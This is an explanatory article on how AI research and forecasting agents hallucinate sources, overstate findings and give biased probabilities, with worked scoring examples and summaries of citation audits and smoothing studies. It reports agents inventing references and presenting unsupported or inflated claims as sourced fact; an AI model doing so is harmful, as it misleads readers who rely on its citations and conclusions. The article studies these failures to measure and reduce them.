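# Hallucination, prompt sensitivity and systematic bias in AI agents that summarise research and estimate probabilities

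## What these agents do and how their errors are measured

A research agent is a large language model (an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) that plans, searches, reads and writes over many steps to answer a question. Companies sell such systems as deep research agents. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts them with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which a program fetches documents related to a question and the model writes its answer from them. A research agent instead chooses its next search based on what it has already read, and it can change its plan as it works. It usually produces a report with citations, often ending with a number, such as a 30% chance of some event.

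Funders, forecasting groups and investors all use these agents. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how the grantmaker GiveWell had a deep research tool compile overviews of 15 to 20 pages on the academic literature behind its grants, then gave them to a second AI step with instructions to criticise GiveWell's own research. Companies such as FutureSearch and Preseen build agents for forecasting. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's agent whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. Founders of such companies also told him that they use their systems to trade shares and bet on prediction markets. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the best AI forecasters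 now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

These agents fail in three main ways. A hallucination is content that an agent presents as fact, or as sourced, when the evidence it had does not support it. Prompt sensitivity is a change in output caused by the prompt's wording or format when the meaning of the question stays the same. Systematic bias is error in the same direction on average, such as probabilities that are usually too high.

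### One question, from prompt to probability

In an invented example, a transport ministry has published a draft limit on the noise of delivery drones, and a user wants to know whether the ministry will adopt it by 30 June. The user specifies in the prompt that adoption counts only if the final text appears in the official gazette by that date, so a press announcement is not enough. The user asks the agent for research, a short rationale and a probability between 0 and 100.

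The agent first splits the question into smaller ones: what stage the draft has reached, how long this ministry usually takes, and who opposes the limit. Then it searches. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's possible actions to three: send a query to a search engine, fetch a page, or stop. A query returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent must choose which pages to open in full. Here it opens the ministry's consultation notice, which gives 31 January as the closing date and May as the planned month for the final text. It also finds a trade newspaper's article on delivery firms' objections, and a law firm's note showing that three of the ministry's last ten rules were published in the gazette within five months of the consultation closing.

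After each round of reading, the agent writes notes and uses them to make its next plan. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this a plan-search-summarise loop and treat the final report as the loop's last summary. In the example, the agent repeats the loop a few more times, finds nothing newer, and stops. Its report describes the state of the draft, cites the pages and gives a probability of 30%.

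Real runs look much like this. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of an agent forecasting whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. The agent read the bill's official page, searched for news, found an industry complaint and a cross-party agreement, returned to the official page and also gave a final estimate of 30%. A typical run in the paper's set-up makes 10 to 20 calls to search and reading tools, sees 50 to 300 snippets and reads 5 to 20 pages in full.

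Each failure has its own way into the loop:

- **Hallucination** enters wherever the agent writes, in the notes as well as in the report. If it writes that the minister has confirmed the May date, and no page it opened contains this, the claim is a fabrication. If it credits the three-in-ten figure to the ministry's notice when the figure comes from the law firm, the claim is a misattribution.
- **Prompt sensitivity** enters at the start. A user who asks whether the limit will "be in force as an adopted text before 1 July" may set off different sub-questions, different searches and a different final number, even with the same rule for settling the question.
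- **Systematic bias** can enter at the last step, where the agent turns evidence into a number. An agent that always trusts official timetables will come out too high on every question of this type. It can also enter earlier, if the searches mostly turn up the ministry's own pages.

An error in an agent's notes does not always reach its final report. In another of Liptay and colleagues' records, about a university strike in Nigeria, the agent noted that a strike already under way meant the question resolved as yes. Two turns later, it corrected itself, noting that the strike had begun two days before the window opened and that the rules excluded it. Checking only the final report would have missed this error, and would also miss one that shaped every later search without appearing in the report.

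### False and unfaithful

A claim is false if it does not match the facts, and unfaithful if the pages the agent read do not support it. A claim can be false but faithful, or true but unfaithful, as four sentences from the drone report would show.

| | The pages support it | The pages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The consultation closes on 31 January." | "The minister once ran an airline." (Correct, but on none of the pages.) |
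| **False** | "The ministry has dropped the fines." (The newspaper printed this by mistake.) | "The ministry plans to publish the final text in March." (The notice gives May.) |

Only the right-hand column contains hallucinations as defined above. The sentence about the fines repeats a mistake in the newspaper, so the remedy is a better source. The sentence about the airline is correct, but the agent did not take it from the evidence.

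Other writers define hallucination differently, so figures from different tests are hard to compare. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to its looser current use for almost any fluent untruth. They argue that whether an output counts as a hallucination always depends on what the evaluator takes as the truth. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no address. A researcher on summarisation would say this contradicts the source, while one who tests general knowledge would call it correct. In *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination if the passage describes water as having a smell.

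*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) writes the two standards as formal rules. Let R be the reference text and c any single claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c.

- Faithfulness: flag the answer if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: flag the answer if, for some claim c, R ⊨ not-c, or c is a specific claim (a date, name or number, for example) and is untrue.

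The first rule flags everything the reference doesn't support, while the second flags only contradictions and actual errors. They therefore differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, like the minister's airline. The second rule still depends on the reference, though, because it flags a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken reference.

There is a case for letting a research agent add true facts that its source doesn't contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. They favoured allowing such additions where they improve the summary. The case is weaker for a cited report, because a reader who follows the citation won't find the added fact and can't tell whether the model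 recalled it correctly or invented it. Forecasts also depend on recent events, about which a model's memory may be out of date. Valjakka and colleagues criticise the faithfulness rule but exempt tasks where the model works from supplied evidence, since faithfulness is often the intended standard there.

Zhan and colleagues divide unfaithful claims into misattributions and fabrications. They first check a cited claim against the document it cites. If that document doesn't support the claim, they check it against everything else the agent retrieved. They count the claim as a misattribution if another retrieved document supports it, and as a fabrication if none does.

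### Noise and bias

The final 30% is a judgement that no page contains, so it needs a different test. Suppose 30% is exactly right on the available evidence, and two agents each answer the drone question five times with the same prompt.

| | Five runs (%) | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 15, 22, 31, 38, 44 | 30 | 0 |
| Agent B | 43, 44, 45, 46, 47 | 45 | +15 |

Agent A is noisy. Any one of its answers may be far from the correct value, but its errors fall on both sides of that value and cancel out in the average. Agent B is biased, so its average is as wrong as its single answers. Its errors are also harder to notice, because a user who runs it twice and gets 44% and 46% may mistake the agreement for accuracy.

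The cancellation in the table is perfect only because the numbers were chosen that way. In general, if runs err independently of each other, the expected squared error of the average of n runs is

bias² + variance / n

where the variance is the average squared distance of single runs from their own long-run mean. Take the variances from the table, 110 for agent A and 2 for agent B. The typical error of agent A is then about 10.5 percentage points for one run, 4.7 for an average of five and 1 for an average of a hundred. For agent B it is 15.1 points for one run and 15.0 for a hundred. More runs shrink the second term of the formula and never touch the first. Even the gain for agent A depends on independence: if all its runs open the same misleading article, they will share that article's error.

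Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the same distinction with a shooting range. Five friends share a rifle, and if its sight is bent, their shots land close together in the wrong place. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, an observer can see the scatter of the shots but not the bias. Similarly, anyone can measure an agent's sampling noise, the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, before the outcome is known, but repeated runs alone don't reveal bias.

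Prompt sensitivity can act as either noise or bias. Across many wordings it looks like noise, and averaging over the wordings reduces it. But most users stick to one template. If that template raises answers by eight points, it does so in every run, and for that user the effect behaves like a bias. To measure prompt sensitivity, an evaluator has to run each wording several times and check whether the averages differ by more than sampling noise would explain.

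The order of correction also matters. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a paper on combining forecasts, describes removing the bias from individual forecasts before combining them.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Outside an invented example nobody knows the right probability. The ministry will adopt the limit by 30 June or it will not, and a forecast of 30% is compatible with both. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts together. The usual measure goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. For N yes-or-no questions, with p the stated probability and y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the modern form is

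Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier's original version adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

Suppose the agent forecast the drone limit and two other rules, and all three dates have passed:

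| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Signed error (p − y) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone noise limit | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| Scooter parking rule | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Airport taxi rule | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | +0.23 | 0.16 |

The Brier score is 0.16, and most of it comes from the taxi rule.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging or feigning certainty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. When q is 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has 0.30. Agent B's average answer of 0.45 has an expected score of 0.2325. Its 15-point overestimate is large enough to change a decision but adds only 0.0225 to the score. The other 0.21 comes from unavoidable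 chance in the outcome, so a handful of resolved questions can't settle whether an agent is biased.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should happen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) checks calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

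A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Liptay and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist who never looks at the radar and forecasts London's long-run rate of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, if 30% of draft regulations pass on time, an agent that answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A second agent that can identify which half of the drafts have a 10% chance and which half have a 50% chance is just as well calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.17. Turtel and colleagues therefore use a method that attributes differences in expected Brier score to bias, noise and information, where information is how closely the forecasts track what happens.

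Neither the Brier score nor the expected calibration error shows whether an agent's probabilities tend to be too high or too low. If a ministry adopts three of ten draft rules on time, an agent that gave each rule a 50% chance and an agent that gave each 10% both have a Brier score of 0.25 and a calibration error of 0.20. The first agent greatly overestimated the chance of adoption and the second greatly underestimated it, but the Brier score squares the errors and the calibration error uses absolute values, so neither reflects the direction of the error. The average signed error does, at +0.20 for the first agent and −0.20 for the second.

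The average signed error can also fail to reveal a systematic bias. Suppose an agent states 30% for events that happen 10% of the time and 70% for an equal number that happen 90% of the time. Its signed errors average zero, although every forecast is 20 points too close to 50%. To detect this, an evaluator has to compute the average signed error separately for low and high forecasts.

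## Invented sources and claims the sources do not support

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, is about something else, or is on the right subject but does not support the claim. Suppose the drone report states that delivery firms have asked for an 18-month delay, and cites a newspaper article. A program can test in a second whether the link opens, and a glance at the page shows whether the article is about drones, but someone has to read the article to find out whether the firms asked for an 18-month delay. Agents do well on the first two checks but much worse on the third.

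### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave when answering 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, and the other eight were search models, which run a web search and then answer. A program requested each of the 23,269 addresses and, when a page failed to load, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past versions of web pages. Rao and colleagues classed a failed link as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, because the page must once have existed, and as hallucinated if it held none.

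Hallucinated links made up between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's total. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Links | Dead links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
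| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues also pooled the links by type of system and found a rate of 10.7% for the deep research agents against 4.8% for the search models. This is weak evidence about deep research agents in general, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not confirm this without access to its internal design.

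Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but this is doubtful. The test can err in both directions, so the rates are rough estimates and the true ones could be lower. If a real page went offline before the Wayback Machine saved a copy, the test counts its address as hallucinated and the rate comes out too high, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The program also counted failed connections as dead links. When they reopened a sample of problem links from a related test in a real browser, about half of the failed connections led to sites that were still running. The rate comes out too low when the program misses an invented address on a site that answers every request with some page. The program also excluded links where the site refused access, but this hardly matters, since 99.7% of the refusals in the sample came from working sites.

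Four OpenAI search models produced about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It had copies of about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent. This difference is hard to explain by gaps in the archive. Most likely, the four search models wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

A related test by Rao and colleagues covered 168,021 links from three search models, which answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. But the links came from the search tools' own records, not from the text of the answers, so a dead link probably reflects an outdated search index or a failed request more often than an invented source.

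Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program called urlhealth, which runs the link test, and let three models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions, so they could replace any link that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper's detailed breakdown gives a higher figure for GPT-5.1 than "under 1%". It lists 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, or 2.4% together. The breakdown covers all the links a model proposed, so it may include some that the model later replaced. A further 10% to 20% of links, depending on the model, gave no clear result, mostly because sites block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues checked a sample of these in a browser and found that about one in nine was dead. How well urlhealth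 works also depends on the model using it. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its links still failed after up to 14 rounds.

These systems date from 2025, and there is less evidence on newer ones. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked deep research agents to find the experiments behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The agents either missed references or invented them, and most produced a dataset that differed from the experts' dataset. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) report that GPT-5.5's references are easier to verify when it does more reasoning before it answers.

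References without a link are harder to check, because no single catalogue lists every publication and one paper may exist in several versions with different titles or dates. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) built a checker that searches different catalogues for different types of source and compares the reference field by field with what it finds. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored an F1 of 0.841 out of a possible 1 at detecting hallucinated references. F1 combines the share of flagged references that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated references that are flagged, so even a purpose-built checker with a recent model makes a fair number of mistakes.

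### Is it about the right subject?

Checking that a source exists does not establish that it is relevant. *BizSage* (2026), a paper that presents a business research agent, reports a check of the references in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. A competing agent, InternAgent-1.5, had only five hallucinated references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of BizSage were comparing a competitor with their own agent, for which they report no hallucinated references among 894, so the 40% figure needs independent confirmation.

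Most agents do better on relevance. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran all three checks on 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the consulting firm PwC. Each model worked as a research agent, searching the web and writing reports with citations. A parser, a program that splits text by fixed rules, paired each sentence with its citation. A second program tested whether the link opened, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) decided whether the page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

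| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

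For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. All 11 frontier models (the leading commercial ones) cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but their scores for whether the sources supported the claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Finding a few working, relevant links is therefore weak evidence that the claims are right.

### Does it support the claim?

For Onweller and colleagues' support scores, the judge gave a sentence 1 if the page supported its facts and 0 if the page contradicted them, did not mention them or left the matter uncertain. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that the other 52% of claims were false, or even that no page the agent had read supported them.

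Their rule for pairing sentences with citations probably lowers the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph in the drone report has three sentences of background from other pages, then a fourth that gives the consultation's closing date and cites the ministry's notice. The parser tests all four against the notice. The three background sentences fail, so the paragraph scores 25% although its only citation is correct. The rule is partly reasonable, because writers often use one citation for several sentences, and a reader can't check background that has no source. But this paragraph is missing a citation, and it is scored as if it had three false ones. The rule can also raise an agent's score, because uncited sentences with no citation after them aren't tested.

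The judge separately compares a sentence with each page it cites. If a sentence cites two pages and each supports half of it, the sentence may score 0 twice.

For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. They don't state whether they did the same for the support check. If they did, a correct claim from the later part of a long document would have scored 0. LLM judges also make mistakes, and although Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, they don't report how often it agreed with people.

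*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, avoids several of these problems with a finer scale. Its judge can mark a citation as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, contradicting it or providing too little material to decide, and labels uncited claims separately. Several sources can jointly support a claim, and a page that fails to load does not count as a contradiction. The judge also assesses the original citation separately from whether the claim holds up against all the available evidence, so a true claim attributed to the wrong source fails only on its citation.

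#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research an agent could do. They set the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) at seven levels, from 2 to 150, and repeated the support check for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
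| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still find suitable pages but get worse at matching facts to their sources as the amount of material grows.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the table. The paper gives no sample sizes or error margins for this test, and some of the percentages are compatible with small samples. The 78.6% could be 11 claims out of 14. At 50 calls, Opus 4.6 scored 98.0% on relevance and 61.2% on support, and the smallest sample that gives both figures is 49 claims. (The main comparison has a similar problem. The paper mentions 130 questions, but one model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions and another on 96.7%. Neither figure is possible with 130 questions, but both are possible with 30.)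 With samples this small, chance could explain part of the 22-point fall for Opus 4.6, although the decline is fairly steady across the seven levels. The 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 is too large to be due to chance.

The scoring rules may also account for some of the decline. An agent with two calls can cite only a page or two and will probably write a short, simple report. With 150 calls, it is likely to write more linking sentences, which the parser would test against the next citation. It is also likely to use details from deep inside long documents, which would be missing from a shortened page. To separate these effects from real confusion, someone would have to rerun the test using whole pages and have a person match sentences to citations.

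#### Unsupported or just miscited

The PwC study checks a claim only against the page it cites, so it cannot separate misattribution from fabrication. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, checked every statement in a report against every source the report listed. They recorded the results in two grids with a row for each statement i and a column for each source j. In the citation grid, C(i, j) is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if not. In the support grid, F(i, j) is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Three of their measures follow:

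- Citation accuracy = Σ C(i, j) × F(i, j) / Σ C(i, j), the share of citations that point to a supporting source.
- Citation thoroughness = Σ C(i, j) × F(i, j) / Σ F(i, j), the share of all the available support that the report cites.
- Unsupported statements = the share of relevant statements whose row in F contains only zeros.

Take three statements from the drone report, which lists the ministry's notice and the law firm's note as its sources:

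| Statement | Cites | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| The consultation closes on 31 January. | Notice | Notice |
| Three of the last ten rules came out within five months. | Notice | Law firm's note |
| The minister has confirmed the May date. | Notice | Neither |

One citation in three is accurate. The report cites one of the two supporting links, so its thoroughness is 50%. One statement in three is unsupported. The claim about the last ten rules is a misattribution, so it lowers citation accuracy but does not count as unsupported.

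Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public search engines and deep research agents 303 questions and published the results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

| Deep research agent | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
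| Copilot (Think Deeper) | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The gap between GPT-5 and the others is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the exact figures are unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The auditors' software could not read the pages behind about 15% of the links. They excluded these pages, so a statement supported only by one of them counted as unsupported. Their judge's decisions on support correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 examples, which they call moderate agreement.

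Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four per report supported the statements they were attached to, yet 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported. Both figures can be true if the accurate citations were mostly on statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant to the question, or if a few unusual reports dominate the averages.

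A report can also give a skewed picture even when each sentence is well supported. Of the agents tested, GPT-5's gave the lowest share of one-sided answers on the debated issues, at 54.7%, and Copilot's gave the highest, at 94.8%. An answer was one-sided if it did not contain both a statement for and a statement against the position in the question.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classifies the failures in whole reports. The team wrote 100 detailed research tasks, a benchmark called FINDER, and collected about 1,000 reports from deep research agents. Five language models proposed labels for the failures, and human experts helped refine these into a list of 14 types, called DEFT. The most common type, at 18.95% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers technical terms, methods and references that look professional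 but have no factual support. The second most common, at 16.30%, was failure to find enough outside information. The two tended to occur together, which suggests that agents often invent material where their search has left a gap.

The 18.95% is a share of the failures that the coders labelled, not of all reports or claims. The word "strategic" implies an intention that nobody tested for.

Figures from different audits can't be combined into a single hallucination rate. The OPPO team also measured citation accuracy and found 5.25% for Perplexity's agent, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had found 58.0%. The two audits differed in their questions, dates and scoring. Comparisons between agents within one audit are more reliable than any audit's absolute numbers.

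### Claims that go further than the source

Many unsupported claims overstate something the source does contain. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims and the quotations offered as proof, separates these overstatements from unsupported additions. If the quotation does not mention the point, the claim is an addition, however strong it sounds. Suppose the law firm's note, besides its three-in-ten figure for this ministry, records that rules that industry opposed tended to take longer.

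- **Unsupported addition:** "The ministry is short of staff." The note does not mention staff.
- **Scope inflation:** "Governments publish only three in ten rules within five months." The note covers one ministry.
- **Causal upgrade:** "Opposition from industry delays rules." The note reports only that the two go together.

Overstatements of this kind are easy to miss because a reader who follows the citation finds the right page and the right number. In the heart-protein study, Romanov and colleagues also gave seven models the articles themselves, with detailed instructions on what to extract. The models reported the two main measurements correctly at least 99% of the time but identified the protein preparation that a measurement came from in only 80.7% of cases, and a correct number attached to the wrong conditions can be as misleading as a wrong number.

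#### Summaries of single studies

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: a statement about a whole category with no quantity ("bariatric surgery is associated with less cancer"), the present tense used to describe what had happened in the study's sample, and a recommendation to act. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation when it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

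Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more, even when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, with a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
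| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of an elephant, but they did not test this explanation. Claude models were the exception throughout, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

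Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the same 100 articles by three of the models and by expert writers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The odds that a summary drew a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models. The digest's writers are specialists writing for other specialists, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press officers.

These errors vary a good deal in seriousness because the test looks at wording. One original text reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed this to "does not significantly increase", which few readers would object to. Another reported that surgeons could safely perform a procedure on patients with blocked leg arteries who had no other surgical option. The summary called the procedure a safe and effective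 treatment, a claim a doctor might act on. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the text's own conclusions.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests a reason for the overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee counted generics, which are unquantified statements about whole categories, such as "the drug helps patients". In the follow-up, laypeople, scientists and language models rated scientific conclusions, some of them generic, and the published version reports that the models gave higher ratings than either group of people. If a model reads a generic as a stronger claim than its author intended, it will tend to write broader summaries. However, the study only compares ratings and does not show that the higher ratings cause the overstatement.

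Models can also overstate evidence after noting that it is weak. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes asking GPT-5 whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. The model noted that no randomised trials existed, but answered "yes" instead of the correct option, "no evidence".

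#### Conclusions from many sources

A research agent usually has to combine many documents, some of which disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems on this, including models released in the second half of 2026. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. On the largest of their four sets of questions, with about 65 reports per system, the results were:

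| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Conclusions with no real basis score below 5. They made up less than 2% of conclusions for every commercial system on every set of questions, and at most 7.4% for QUEST. So the main conclusions in recent systems' reports usually have some basis, but they are often too strong. The test covers only the conclusions, so the reports may still contain invented details elsewhere. It is also a demanding test, since one model is used solely to find evidence against each conclusion, and few human reviews would get a perfect score.

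The Claude result differs from what Peters and Chin-Yee found, but their models summarised a single text and did not have to weigh conflicting documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found the fewest unsupported or miscited sentences in the parts of a research system that summarise one document at a time.

Systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more, with Gemini at the extreme, but differences between the systems themselves may explain this trend. Within a single system, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of documents a report cites and the smoothing in its conclusions (a correlation of 0.03). The trend is therefore weak evidence that smoothing is connected to the decline in support that Onweller and colleagues saw as agents searched more.

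How much of each document an agent reads may matter more. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. An agent that reads only a scientific paper's abstract, as many do because the full text is behind a paywall, may also pick up an overstatement from it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated the strength of each paper's main result twice, once from the abstract and once from the discussion section. In some fields, mostly outside the social sciences and humanities, it rated the result as stronger when reading the abstract. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

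## How errors start and spread during a research run

When a search returns nothing, an agent can leave the point out, report that it found nothing, or make up something plausible. The OPPO team's results suggest that agents often make something up. They do so partly because of how companies train and test the underlying model, and partly because of how the agent handles its material during the run.

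### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage produces false statements even if every document is accurate. Unlike spelling, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn. If the birthday rarely appears in the training text, the model will still produce a plausible date. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong at this stage.

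Later training is supposed to teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models pull the other way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as simply right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected scores are:

- Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
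- Abstain: 0

If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance scores zero, guessing has the higher expected score whenever p, the probability of being right, is above zero. Suppose the drone agent has a 30% chance of being right that delivery firms want an 18-month delay. Stating this as fact scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If each wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a one-point penalty, the threshold is 50%, and the guess about the delay scores −0.4 points on average. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%.

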